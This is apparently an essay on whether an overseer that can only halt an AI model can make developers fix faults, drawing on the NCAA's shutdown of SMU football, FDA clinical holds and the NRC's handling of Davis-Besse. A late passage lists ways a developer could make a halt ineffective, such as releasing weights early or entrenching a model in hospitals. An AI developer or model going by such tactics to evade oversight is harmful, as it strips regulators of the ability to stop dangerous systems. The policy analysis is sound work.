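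Rival universities arrived the next day to recruit SMU's players. CBS Sports' *30 years later* (2017) reports that the team had only three winning seasons in the next thirty years, and that the university missed out when the other big football programmes formed richer leagues. The NCAA had not shut down another major football programme by 2017. Daniels cites a 2002 count of twenty other college programmes that had qualified for the penalty over fifteen years but did not receive it.

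One of the 21 eligible programmes was closed, a rate of just under 5%. Heron's developer would pay to repair Heron only if the chance of a halt were more than twice that.

The penalty also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Players lost their team, and SMU's opponents lost games and shared revenue. Gene Marsh, a law professor who spent nine years on the infractions committee, told CBS Sports that a shutdown was "punching the wrong dummy". He would rather take away so many scholarships that the fans and trustees behind the cheating have to watch a bad team.

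Still, the power may have deterred some cheating. CBS Sports counted 50 major cases in top-level football in the thirty years after SMU's punishment, down from 102 in the thirty years before. One lawyer experienced in such cases thought universities had become more careful. But CBS Sports doubted that fear had cleaned up the sport, and the number of cases depends on how hard the NCAA looks as well as on how much universities cheat.

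The NCAA could also spare the other twenty because it had milder penalties, such as scholarship cuts and bans on television appearances. A halt-only body could only have closed those programmes or done nothing, and we don't know how many it would have closed. So the case is good evidence that an overseer with milder penalties will avoid repeating a devastating halt, but weaker evidence about an overseer that can only halt.

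### Smaller and less certain halts

Supporters of a halt power can reply that a halt doesn't have to be total or certain. With brinkmanship, for example, the oversight body only has to create a risk of a halt.

Suppose a fault in Heron does 1 unit of harm and a suspension would do the overseer 3 units of harm. Nobody would believe a threat of certain suspension. But a one-in-five chance of suspension does the overseer only 0.6 units of harm on average, which is less than the harm from the fault, and the chance is still high enough to make the developer pay for the repair. In principle, an uncertain threat can deal with faults too small to justify a certain halt.

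If the developer refuses, the overseer must decide whether to order a suspension that would do the overseer 3 units of harm to prevent 1. It will probably back down, and the developer can foresee this. The risk of a suspension therefore has to come from something the overseer doesn't fully control, such as a court case or public anger after an attack on a hospital.

A partial halt avoids that difficulty because the overseer can bear the consequences of ordering it. It could suspend Heron for three days, for example, or only for new customers. In a similar case in 2005, the NCAA's infractions committee considered closing the men's basketball programme at Baylor University after a scandal that included the murder of a player, academic fraud and hidden drug tests. It chose a lesser penalty that it was willing to impose, restricting the team to games within its own league for one season. The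 programme survived, and by 2017 the team was better than it had ever been.

The threat of a partial halt may also have worked in 1989, when Oklahoma State University faced the loss of three home football games. Its lawyer told CBS Sports that the university kept the games only because it cooperated. It still lost 20 scholarships and was kept off television for two years, so we can't say that the threatened halt alone made it cooperate.

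In 2012, many people thought the NCAA's president had used the possibility of a shutdown to make Pennsylvania State University accept other severe penalties over a child abuse scandal. If so, the halt power was valuable because it helped the NCAA impose lesser sanctions, which a halt-only body cannot do.

A partial halt can also do damage that outlasts it. SMU's punishment was well short of the two-year maximum, but the team did not recover, because the players left. An AI developer's customers might likewise move to a competitor during a three-week suspension and not return. An overseer with the legal authority to halt a single function, such as Heron's ability to analyse hospital software, can in effect set conditions, so it is no longer a halt-only body.

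### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Some economic models are more favourable to the halt power. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three ways to regulate a risky product. Under liability, a firm pays for harm if the product turns out to be bad. Under withdrawal regulation, an authority can order the product off the market. Under authorisation, the firm needs the authority's approval to launch, and the authority can also order a withdrawal later.

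In their model, a product is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at the start. Let *q* be the probability that it is good, given the evidence so far. The firm pays for tests before launch, and *q* rises or falls with the results. The ideal policy is to launch once *q* reaches an upper threshold and to abandon the product if *q* falls to a lower one. Evidence keeps arriving after launch, and if *q* drops far enough, the product should be withdrawn. For example, the ideal policy might be to launch at 80% and withdraw at 40%. An unregulated firm profits whether the product is good or bad, so it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

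The prospect of a withdrawal changes what the firm does before launch, so a halt can have an effect before anyone orders it. The firm has a reason to test for longer, because a product launched with stronger evidence is likely to stay on the market longer. When testing is cheap enough, the firm launches later than it would under a liability rule that made it withdraw at the same point.

The best mix of powers depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the firm. If the benefit is small, the authority should combine approval and withdrawal with liability, because the firm would otherwise spend too long testing unpromising products. If the benefit is large, the authority should drop liability and set lenient standards, so that the firm has enough reason to keep testing. AI developers would no doubt place their models in this second case, where a body that could only block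 releases and recall products would have all the powers it needs.

These results depend on the authority sticking to its withdrawal threshold. Henry and colleagues note that surveillance after approval is difficult even for drugs, which keeps the regulator from ordering withdrawals in time. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, studied activities that reveal their effects only after they begin and are costly to undo, such as company mergers. They worked out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. In such cases the power to halt later isn't worth having, so the regulator has to rely on the approval decision alone.

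Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, applied similar reasoning to AI and found a weakness in financial penalties. Economists often recommend a tax equal to the harm an activity causes. But developers and regulators disagree about how risky an algorithm is, and the regulator can't observe a developer's expectations. If the regulator sees a 10% chance of $1 billion in damage and the developer sees a 1% chance, the expected charge for that damage is $100 million by the regulator's estimate and $10 million by the developer's. An optimistic developer will therefore release an algorithm that the regulator thinks is too dangerous. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, and after a trial decide whether to release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it. In their model, this approach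 achieves the best possible outcome for society, while the tax does not.

Henry and colleagues reach a different verdict from Romer and Rosenthal partly because they ask a different question. In their model, the product is good or bad and the firm can't improve it, so a yes or a no is the right kind of answer. In Romer and Rosenthal's budget model, the proposer chooses how much to offer, and the power to refuse secures only the least the other side would accept. AI regulation involves both kinds of question. An overseer deciding whether anyone should release Heron at all may need only the power to halt, but one that wants better filters will usually need more.

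### Where the two positions part

Both sides can agree that a binding halt is better than advice, and that an overseer is better off with milder powers as well. They disagree about how much a halt achieves when an overseer has little else. That depends on seven questions:

- Do companies improve their plans when a regulator halts them routinely, or do they do the minimum needed to restart? Clinical holds are a good test, because the FDA uses them regularly.

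- Will an overseer stop something people depend on? The figures above suggest that it will tolerate more danger as the cost of stopping rises. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a troubling precedent, because its regulator let it keep running in 2001 after staff had drafted a shutdown order.

- Does a power weaken when nobody uses it? Daniels thinks a drastic power can do its work unused, while Braithwaite expects companies to stop believing in it. The history of medical research suspensions includes both long quiet periods and sudden closures.

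- Who influences the decision? The calculations above assume an overseer that wants safety. A captured one may accept a safety level of 2 even when a halt would cost the public nothing.

- Can a fixed trigger replace the overseer's judgment? It would remove the temptation to back down, but people may change their behaviour as they approach it. Stock-exchange circuit breakers have this problem.

- What have halts of AI systems achieved so far? The US government's action against two Claude models in June 2026 is one of the few cases in which an outside body made a developer withdraw a model.

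- Can developers avoid a halt or make it ineffective? A company might publish a model's weights before anyone objects, or sign up so many hospitals that no overseer would dare to switch the model off.

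## Whether the threat works in routine use, judged by clinical holds

The FDA orders several hundred clinical holds a year, while the agencies Daniels studied rarely use their most drastic powers. Drug companies therefore have plenty of evidence about what leads to a hold and how to get it lifted. If routine halts make companies improve their plans, drug trials are a good place to look for that improvement.

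Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an application describing the drug, the animal tests and the plan for the trial. The applicant, known as the sponsor, may be a company, a university or a single researcher. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026) explains that US law bans shipping unapproved drugs across state lines, and that the application is a request for an exemption from that ban. A sponsor that ignored a hold would be giving people a drug without that exemption.

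### Thirty days to object

A new application takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a hold or clears the trial sooner, according to FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). The trial can therefore begin without the FDA's approval. Reviewers who still have doubts on day 30 must either let it begin or order a hold.

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a hold. The agency can stop a trial that would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or one whose investigators aren't qualified to run it. It can also stop a later-stage trial whose design clearly can't meet its stated aims. Perhaps the most useful ground is that the application contains too little information to assess the risks. This lets the FDA stop a trial because the sponsor hasn't done the tests, without having to prove that the drug is dangerous.

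Before ordering a clinical hold, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. If that fails, the director of the review division decides whether to order a hold and can do so by telephone. A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold stops only some of them or part of one. When the FDA suspends an ongoing trial, the sponsor can't enrol anyone new and must normally take existing patients off the drug, though the agency can let them continue for their own safety.

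The FDA then has 30 days to explain the hold in writing. Letters from its drug centre, which handles most medicines, also state what the sponsor must do to address the problems and restart the trial. The FDA has another 30 days to lift the hold, narrow it or keep it in place, starting only when the sponsor has answered every point.

These rules partly provide the assurance that Schelling thought a threat needs, since a sponsor knows what to fix and when the FDA will answer. But the assurance is imperfect, because the FDA can continue a hold over new problems it finds in the sponsor's response. A sponsor that disagrees can appeal within the agency. If all its trials stay on hold for a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status.

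### What happened to 1,410 applications

The FDA keeps applications confidential, so the public usually hears about a hold only if the sponsor announces it. The best evidence comes from researchers who searched the drug centre's internal database for every first-time application it received in fiscal 2013 (October 2012 to September 2013). They read the hold letters and checked what had happened to each held application a year later.

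The centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days, whereas the EPA vetoed at most one wetland permit in 100,000. About half the applications came from commercial sponsors and half from research sponsors such as universities, and the two groups had almost the same number of holds, 60 and 65. These figures show no sign that commercial pressure made companies more reckless than academics.

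Weaknesses in the trial plan contributed to 67 of the holds, drug quality to 60 and animal tests to 39. Some applications had more than one kind of problem. Many of the faults were basic. Twenty-two applications lacked proper certificates showing what was in the drug, and seven left out all or major parts of the section on how it was made. Of the 67 holds over the trial plan, 62 were unrelated to harm already seen in people. In those cases, the sponsors had typically failed to say how they would choose patients safely, watch for side effects or decide when to stop giving the drug. In the other five, the sponsors had overlooked dangers already known from the same drug or similar ones.

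Within a year, 64 of the 125 applications had come off hold, and the other 61 were still on hold or withdrawn. For the 64, the median wait was 111 days, and the range was 32 to 341. If the FDA took its full 30 days to write the letter and another 30 to consider the answer, a sponsor with the median wait would have had 51 days to fix the problem. Applications for rare-disease drugs came off hold more often (19 of 25) than those for other drugs (45 of 100).

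So the FDA often gets the changes it asks for. But a sponsor that forgets a certificate isn't defying the agency, and it will usually supply the certificate when a regulator points out the omission. These holds look more like returning incomplete paperwork than the contest of threats that Daniels described. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would respond if it understood an overseer's objection and wanted to release its model anyway.

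### Later counts

According to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), the drug centre ordered 380 holds in fiscal 2022, up from 234 in 2018 and 198 in 2012. The 2022 total consists of 259 full holds and 121 partial ones. These totals include suspensions of trials already under way, so we can't compare them directly with the 125 holds on new applications in fiscal 2013.

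The FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies among other products, ordered another 115 holds in calendar 2022. A Wall Street Journal review, excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023), counted 747 across the whole agency by mid-December 2022, compared with an annual average of 664 from 2017 to 2021 and 557 in the five years before that. The two centres' figures add up to only 495. The periods differ slightly, but that hardly explains a gap of about 250, so the two counts probably use different definitions of a hold.

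A rise in holds could mean that the FDA has become stricter, that sponsors have become more careless or that there are more trials. Pink Sheet found that holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, but in March 2023 two members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, wrote to the FDA's biologics centre with concerns about a reported increase. They thought the centre was using holds for problems it could have settled by talking to the sponsor. The centre's director, Peter Marks, attributed the high number of holds to growth in trials, inexperienced sponsors and missing information, and said his staff's workload was also a factor.

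Workload matters because of the 30-day deadline. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may begin asking questions on day 29, and that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. He also described a suspicion that the agency asks questions to gain time because the deadline is so short. An overseer that must object by a deadline has an incentive to halt first and finish its review later, especially if halting has few consequences for the overseer. The FDA now tells its biologics reviewers to aim to request missing information by day 21.

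### Applications that never reach a hold

These counts exclude sponsors that change their plans or withdraw before the FDA orders anything. Suppose the agency receives 1,000 applications and finds serious faults in 180. It puts 90 on hold and persuades 60 sponsors by telephone to change their plans, and the other 30 withdraw. Its recorded hold rate would be 9%, even though it had stopped or changed 18% of the trials. If reviewers then became better at settling problems early, the hold rate would fall while their influence stayed the same.

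The most detailed study of this hidden influence covers expanded access, in which a seriously ill patient receives an unapproved drug outside a trial. In *Ten-Year Experience for the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, Part 2*, Jarow, Lemery and Bugin examined almost 9,000 requests to the FDA's drug centre over ten years. The FDA allowed 99.3% and refused 62. Some refusals had little to do with danger. For example, the most common reasons for refusing emergency requests were that the patient was stable on existing treatment and that the situation wasn't an emergency.

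But in a random sample of 150 non-emergency requests that the FDA allowed, it had recommended changes to the dose, safety monitoring or patient consent in 11%. Changes were therefore far more common than refusals. We don't know how many doctors would have accepted the same advice from an agency that couldn't refuse the request.

Withdrawals are harder to trace. The fiscal 2013 researchers tracked them only among applications already on hold. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*, a study of 739 applications to test plant-based drugs, counts early withdrawals together with holds. Combined, they made up about a quarter of the FDA's first responses, nearly three times the hold rate for all drugs in fiscal 2013. We can't tell how much of the difference comes from withdrawals and how much from plant-based drugs being harder to assess.

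A sponsor can also end a trial before the FDA suspends it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Withdrawal of an IND* (1987), a sponsor may withdraw an application in effect at any time "without prejudice", meaning the withdrawal itself doesn't count against the sponsor. The sponsor must then stop all trials under the application and, if safety was the reason, tell the FDA, the investigators and the ethics boards. Some sponsors will withdraw because they expect a hold and others because they have found the danger themselves, so the threat of a hold explains only some withdrawals.

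### How sponsors respond to the threat

The most direct evidence that sponsors react to the threat of a hold in advance is an FDA complaint that they submit too much data. In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, published by the FDA in 2026, Karim Mikhail, acting director of the biologics centre, wrote that sponsors don't know what the agency needs for an early trial. "Fearing clinical holds, they routinely over-submit data," he wrote, adding that this causes needless delay. Mikhail was arguing for reform and had reason to stress the problem. Still, if sponsors submit more data than the FDA wants, they must be taking the threat seriously.

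Companies can also fear holds far more than the record warrants. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that worry about a hold can influence whether manufacturers give patients expanded access. A patient too ill to join a trial may die while taking the drug, and the company fears that the FDA will then halt its whole programme. Yet FDA slides published by the National Academies list only two full or partial holds for this reason among 1,033 commercial drug programmes over ten years, or about 0.2%. The agency lifted one months later, and the other was a partial hold limited to one group of patients.

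Such exaggerated fear leads to excessive caution, which harms patients who have run out of treatments, though an overseer that wanted only caution might welcome it. An AI developer that overestimated the chance of a halt might similarly withhold a useful model, or send its overseer more test results than anyone had time to read.

The FDA is trying to make its demands clearer. In June 2026 it proposed a pilot programme in which hospitals and other research institutions help sponsors prepare applications, "with the goal of minimizing the need for clinical holds" (FDA, *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development*, 2026). The agency launched the pilot on 15 September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). It is part of an effort to win back early trials from China, where, by Mikhail's account, companies finish in nine months what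 can take two years in the United States. The programme mainly changes what happens before the 30-day review begins, as Wicks points out in *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* (2026). If the pilot works, the FDA will order fewer holds while keeping its full power to impose them.

### What a hold costs a company

Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, searched company announcements and calls with investors for holds on cancer drugs. They found 39 between 2016 and 2021. Twenty-nine followed harm to patients or signs that a drug was toxic, seven concerned manufacturing and three had other causes. The median hold lasted 74 days for toxicity and 108 for manufacturing. Trials were cleared to resume after all seven manufacturing holds, but after only 18 of the 29 toxicity holds. Of the other 11 toxicity holds, six ended with the programme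 terminated and five were still in force.

Among companies worth less than $10 billion, the median share price fell 15% when a toxicity hold became public. For a company worth $1 billion, that is a loss of $150 million. If skipping a safety test raised the chance of such a hold by ten percentage points, the expected loss would be $15 million, more than enough to justify a $5 million test. The median fall for larger companies was zero. They usually have other drugs to sell, so a hold on one drug matters less to investors.

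The 15% figure probably overstates the cost of the hold itself. Investors often learn about the hold and the harm to patients at the same time, and a death in a trial would lower the share price even if the FDA did nothing. Snyder and colleagues found that prices recovered more after manufacturing holds than after toxicity holds, perhaps because investors still worry about a drug's side effects once the trial resumes. Lifting a hold can be worth a great deal to a small company. Shares in Fulcrum Therapeutics rose 38.5% in August 2023 on news that the FDA had lifted a hold on its sickle cell drug, according to BioWorld.

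The sample leaves out holds that companies didn't announce. This probably makes holds look more damaging than they are, because a large company may not bother to announce a minor one. The sample also leaves out companies that no longer existed, which makes holds look less damaging. The researchers didn't adjust for movements in the wider stock market.

Some companies challenge holds in court. Regenxbio sued the FDA in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, complaining that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later, before the drug had reached the market. Pink Sheet doesn't report a court ruling, and we can't tell from the timing alone whether the FDA acted because of the lawsuit or new evidence.

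### Did the trials become safer?

The number of holds doesn't show whether the threat works. Such a count covers how often the FDA objected and how often it later withdrew the objection, but not how many people would have been hurt without the holds. Researchers would need to compare injuries in similar trials that faced stricter and more lenient review. They might do this by finding reviewers who differ in how readily they recommend a hold, then comparing what happened to patients in the borderline trials they reviewed.

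Individual cases show that holds can change what companies do. In 2014 the FDA imposed a partial hold on CytRx's cancer drug aldoxorubicin after a patient who had received it outside the company's trials died. RAPS, a society for people who work in health regulation, reported that CytRx was amending every trial of the drug to screen patients more carefully and check the salts in their blood before each dose. These are real precautions, but nobody can tell from one case how many deaths they prevented.

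Juno Therapeutics had a much worse experience with JCAR015, a treatment that re-engineers a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. Three of the first 20 patients in its trial died, and the FDA put the trial on hold in July 2016. Suspicion first fell on fludarabine, a drug that prepares the body for the treatment, and the hold lasted only five days. Two more patients died after the trial resumed, and a second hold followed in November. Juno moved to a redesigned treatment, JCAR017, which the FDA eventually approved.

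After the first hold, Juno addressed a suspected cause of the deaths but kept the treatment itself. The second hold led to a new product with a different method of selecting and modifying the cells. Juno lost about $1.4 billion in market value at each announcement, so the size of the loss doesn't explain why the responses differed. They differed because the evidence had changed. A halt gives a company a reason to fix a problem, but the fix works only if someone has correctly identified the cause.

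Snyder and colleagues think that holds may lead to better treatments and don't necessarily prevent approval. Of the 40 cancer drugs from small companies that the FDA approved in 2020 and 2021, nine had been on hold at some point. This shows that a drug can be approved after a hold, but a list of approved drugs can't show how many good drugs were never approved because of one.

### Why the FDA can keep using it

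A clinical hold usually disrupts few people outside the company. An early trial may have a few dozen patients, and no hospital has organised its work around the drug. Sometimes nobody is taking it. In early 2026, the vaccine maker Valneva said the FDA was about to put further tests of its chikungunya vaccine on hold. No study was vaccinating anyone at the time (MedCity News, 2026). An AI overseer can also avoid disrupting many people if it blocks a model before release, but not once the model has millions of users.

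Delay is also easier to bear in drug development, which takes years. The median hold of 111 days in the fiscal 2013 study is a small part of that time. A new AI model may have only months before a better one replaces it, so a hold of the same length could wipe out much of its commercial value. That makes the threat stronger, but also gives the developer more reason to fight a hold.

Partial holds also help, because the FDA can replace a full hold with a partial one that lets a trial resume under specific restrictions. Almost a third of the drug centre's holds in fiscal 2022 were partial. A halt-only body would have to stop or allow the whole model, even if it objected only to one function.

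An AI body could copy some of the procedure, such as written reasons, restart conditions and a deadline for considering the developer's answer. The FDA's experience would be harder to copy. Its drug centre sees about 1,500 new applications a year and publishes detailed guidance on what they should contain, while OpenAI's committee reviews one company's models in private. The FDA can also stop a trial because the sponsor hasn't supplied enough evidence. An AI body required to prove that a model was dangerous would often have to let it through.

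Above all, a sponsor that gets its trial restarted still needs the FDA's permission to sell the drug. BioWorld reported that the agency put two of Regenxbio's gene therapies on hold in January 2026 over a single tumour in one participant. The FDA's deadline for deciding whether to approve one of them, RGX-121, was close. Regenxbio objected that the two were separate therapies and that RGX-121's safety record in more than 30 patients hadn't changed. But even after the hold ended, it would need the same agency's approval to sell the drug. The FDA can also act after approval. About five months before the hold, it had suspended the licence for Valneva's vaccine after some recipients developed an illness like chikungunya.

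For an AI body that can only halt deployment, the best substitute for this later control is the chance to block the developer's next model. A developer that expects several more reviews has some reason to cooperate, but only if it believes its conduct on one model will affect how the body treats the next.

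## Whether the body will bear the cost of stopping, judged by nuclear shutdown orders

Stopping a power reactor disrupts far more people than holding up a drug trial. The owner loses its sales, other power stations have to replace its electricity, and the regulator has to defend its order to the company, the courts and politicians. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a shutdown anyway. In November 2001 it came within days of ordering one at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but it let the reactor run until the following February. In March, workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. GAO, in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

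### Cracks in similar reactors

The fuel at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel full of very hot water under high pressure. The vessel's lid, known as the head, is about six inches thick, and 69 metal tubes called nozzles pass through it. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode the steel. If a crack grew most of the way around a nozzle, the pressure could blow the nozzle out, and the cooling water would escape through the hole. If the emergency systems then failed too, the fuel would probably melt.

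In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks of this kind. On 3 August the NRC wrote to the operators of all similar reactors. It thought 12 reactors, including Davis-Besse, already had cracks or were the most likely to have them. It asked the operators of those 12 to inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. To inspect the nozzles, they would have to shut their reactors down.

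*NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002), a report by the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reconstructs what happened next. Staff admitted that they had no scientific reason for choosing 31 December. They wanted to give operators time to book scarce inspection equipment and to inspect during shutdowns already planned.

By November, 10 of the 12 reactors had passed an inspection or had one scheduled before the deadline. Gunter and Lochbaum (2002), in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, credit the threat of an order with changing Dominion Energy's plans for two reactors in Virginia. Both men worked for groups critical of the NRC, which makes their crediting its threat somewhat more credible. The NRC gave a reactor in Michigan 19 extra days because it had been out of service earlier in the year. That left Davis-Besse, whose operator, FirstEnergy,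 wanted to delay the inspection until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002.

### The draft order

On 21 November the NRC's executive director, William Travers, sent the five commissioners a draft order that the staff intended to issue about a week later. The draft, attached to Travers's memorandum (2001), would have required FirstEnergy to shut the reactor by 31 December. FirstEnergy could have restarted it only after inspecting every nozzle and satisfying the staff with the results. The order would have stayed in force even if FirstEnergy asked for a hearing.

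The evidence was indirect but strong. Davis-Besse was one of seven American reactors from the same manufacturer, and the operators of the other six had all found cracks and leaks. Three of those six had the more dangerous cracks that run around a nozzle. By its own account, FirstEnergy had examined 65 of the 69 nozzles by camera in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. The plant's licence allowed no leak through this part of the reactor. The staff thought it "highly probable" that Davis-Besse was leaking and therefore already breaking its licence.

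FirstEnergy disputed the danger. It also told officials that an extra shutdown would be expensive, could strain winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio, and would expose inspectors to more radiation. The company had estimated that stopping in January would keep the plant out of service for 45 days instead of 34, according to the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006). Most of the extra cost would have been for replacement power.

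### Why the NRC dropped the order

On 27 November an NRC manager phoned FirstEnergy's president, told him the order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue it. That afternoon FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, six weeks earlier than planned, and to run it slightly cooler until then. It also offered to postpone maintenance on emergency equipment and assign someone to handle a critical step in emergency cooling.

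The next day, 12 to 16 NRC staff debated the offer and voted twice. In the first vote, three people preferred issuing the order to accepting the offer. For the second, the manager running the meeting asked whether anyone expected a nozzle to blow out, or another serious safety event, before 16 February, and nobody did. But the draft order was based on a lack of assurance that the plant was safe, and staff could lack that assurance while agreeing that an accident was unlikely. The three dissenters chose not to file a formal objection. On 29 November Samuel Collins, the director of the NRC's reactor office, accepted the offer.

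An internal email that Gunter and Lochbaum reproduce gives a rough measure of what the threat had achieved. Its author, Rich Barrett, counted a month of crack growth at the normal temperature as one unit. Stopping on 31 December would allow one more unit and stopping at the end of March would allow four. FirstEnergy's offer meant two and a half months at 84% of the normal growth rate, or

2.5 × 0.84 = 2.1 units.

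So the threat had removed 1.9 of the three units in dispute. "That's a pretty good compromise," Barrett wrote.

Most of that gain came from the earlier date. One NRC official told GAO that the company's measures were "window dressing". Staff had expected the assigned operator to reduce the risk significantly, but after accepting the offer they learned that this person would also have other duties. They had also told the commissioners' advisers that the plant did not explicitly meet four of the NRC's five safety principles. The NRC promised FirstEnergy a written assessment and delivered it a year later.

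### What an order would have cost the NRC

FirstEnergy would have paid for the shutdown, but the NRC expected an order to burden it with litigation. A senior official told the inspector general that this burden led the agency to seek a "guaranteed win" before acting. That made it reluctant to act in unclear cases, and he thought Davis-Besse was one. Federal rules allowed the NRC to act if it lacked reasonable assurance that a plant was safe, but many staff wanted absolute proof that FirstEnergy had broken a rule. GAO called this a Catch-22 because the NRC could get that proof only by shutting down the plant to inspect it.

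The staff also had to defend their deadline. In August they had picked 31 December to spare operators trouble, so they had no good answer in November when the commissioners' advisers asked why the plant would be safe on that date but not on 5 January. An order to stop at once would have been easier to defend. One manager wrote that the NRC could justify such an order, but that it would be "punitive" to make a plant sit idle for a month waiting for inspection equipment.

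Staff also worried about reputations. One manager thought a shutdown order would shake confidence in the nuclear industry, and a senior official said they had considered how much FirstEnergy would lose if inspectors then found no cracks. An overseer that halts on suspicion will often look foolish. If it stops ten plants that each have a 10% chance of a dangerous fault, it should expect to find nine of them sound. The owners of those nine will know how much money the shutdown cost them, but nobody will be able to point to the accident it prevented at the tenth.

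The legal battle that officials feared at Davis-Besse would probably never have happened. FirstEnergy's president told the inspector general that he had spoken to Collins shortly before 21 November. He had told Collins that if the staff remained unconvinced, a phone call would be enough for the company to shut the plant before the deadline, without an order. Collins confirmed that the company had offered to stop voluntarily. When an NRC manager did phone, he asked for alternatives to stopping. In the take-it-or-leave-it model described earlier, an overseer tolerates more danger as a halt becomes more burdensome. The NRC seems to have done so because it overestimated that burden.

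### Successful bargaining or a failure to act

The inspector general concluded that the NRC had made the decision "in large part" to spare FirstEnergy expense. Replying for all the commissioners in January 2003, the NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He wrote that the NRC considered costs only once it was satisfied about safety, and that its August letter had allowed operators to justify a later date. He also argued that the order had become unnecessary because FirstEnergy had agreed to a February shutdown. He conceded only that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner and made sure they understood what the company was offering.

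Meserve was right about the cracks. The February inspection found 24 of them in five nozzles, but only one ran around a nozzle, and it was 1.18 inches long and did not go all the way through. The staff had predicted worse. His point about hindsight was also fair, since nobody at the NRC knew about the hole in the reactor head when the agency made its decision.

The dispute over money is harder to settle. Officials clearly discussed FirstEnergy's costs, and Collins defended considering them as long as safety was maintained. But that doesn't prove the NRC would have issued the order if a shutdown had been cheap. GAO found no records that either supported or refuted the inspector general's conclusion.

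GAO's own criticism was that the NRC had no guidance for deciding when to shut a plant. Staff had borrowed guidance for changes to a plant's licence, had not always followed it, and had recorded so little that GAO couldn't judge whether the decision was reasonable. GAO also thought the NRC's risk estimate was flawed. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a serious loss of cooling water at 2% a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the fuel at 0.27%. Multiplying the two gives

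0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054,

or 54 in a million per year. The plant's normal risk of fuel damage was between 40 and 66 in a million, so the suspected cracks roughly doubled it. Under the borrowed guidance, the NRC would generally reject any change that added more than 10 in a million.

The NRC objected that this was the risk of running for a whole year, when FirstEnergy wanted only about seven more weeks. In comments on GAO's draft, NRC (2004) gave the added risk as about 5 in a million, which its guidance allowed. (Seven weeks is 0.13 of a year, so multiplying the yearly risk by 0.13 actually gives 7 in a million.) But GAO pointed to separate guidance on temporarily relaxing a plant's safety rules, which suggested a limit of 0.5 in a million. That limit is the fairer comparison because it was meant for temporary risks, and even the NRC's preferred figure was ten times as high.

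The estimate mattered because it made a shutdown look wasteful. If an accident would cost $200 billion, a risk of 5 in a million is an expected loss of only $1 million, far less than the cost of weeks of replacement power. The NRC isn't supposed to balance basic safety against money in this way, but an official who has seen such a small number will find it hard to insist on a shutdown. The estimate left out corrosion, the damage that had actually occurred, and GAO's consultants thought its large uncertainty made it of questionable value.

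The record supports parts of both accounts. The threat of an order moved the shutdown forward by six weeks, a success for a power the NRC never used. But the NRC gave up a deadline that its own staff had called necessary for safety, in return for measures it had barely analysed, and the company had already offered to stop if asked. Meserve's explanation also doesn't resolve the staff's lack of assurance on 21 November that the nozzles were sound, because an agreement to inspect them on 16 February provided no evidence of their condition.

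The delay probably did less harm than the size of the hole suggests. The corrosion had taken years, and the NRC was right to say that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same damage. An order would have ended the danger 47 days sooner. During that time, the water was held in by a lining less than a third of an inch thick that was not designed to hold pressure.

### What FirstEnergy had told the NRC

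In January 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC between September and November 2001. In one letter, the company claimed that workers had inspected the entire head in 1996, although the engineer who did the inspection knew that he couldn't see all of it. In another, it claimed that workers had cleaned the head in 2000 so that they could examine the bare metal in 2002, but they had left substantial deposits of boric acid on it.

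Both claims affected the NRC's decision. The company's risk assessment assumed the 1996 inspection had taken place as described. The NRC's staff also believed that workers had tried to clean the head, and that a leak onto a clean head would leave only dry crystals, which don't corrode steel. They therefore saw no reason to include corrosion in their estimate.

But the NRC's own inspectors at the plant knew about acid deposits on the head and clogged air monitors, according to GAO, though they didn't realise what these meant and didn't fully pass the information on. The NRC also regarded FirstEnergy as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

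FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million. In the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), an official said the sum reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. The NRC had separately imposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. If the company gained about $28 million, penalties totalling $33.45 million would have deterred it only if it had thought its chance of getting caught was above 84%. A halt-only body, though, would have had no penalty for lying.

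### Keeping a stopped plant shut

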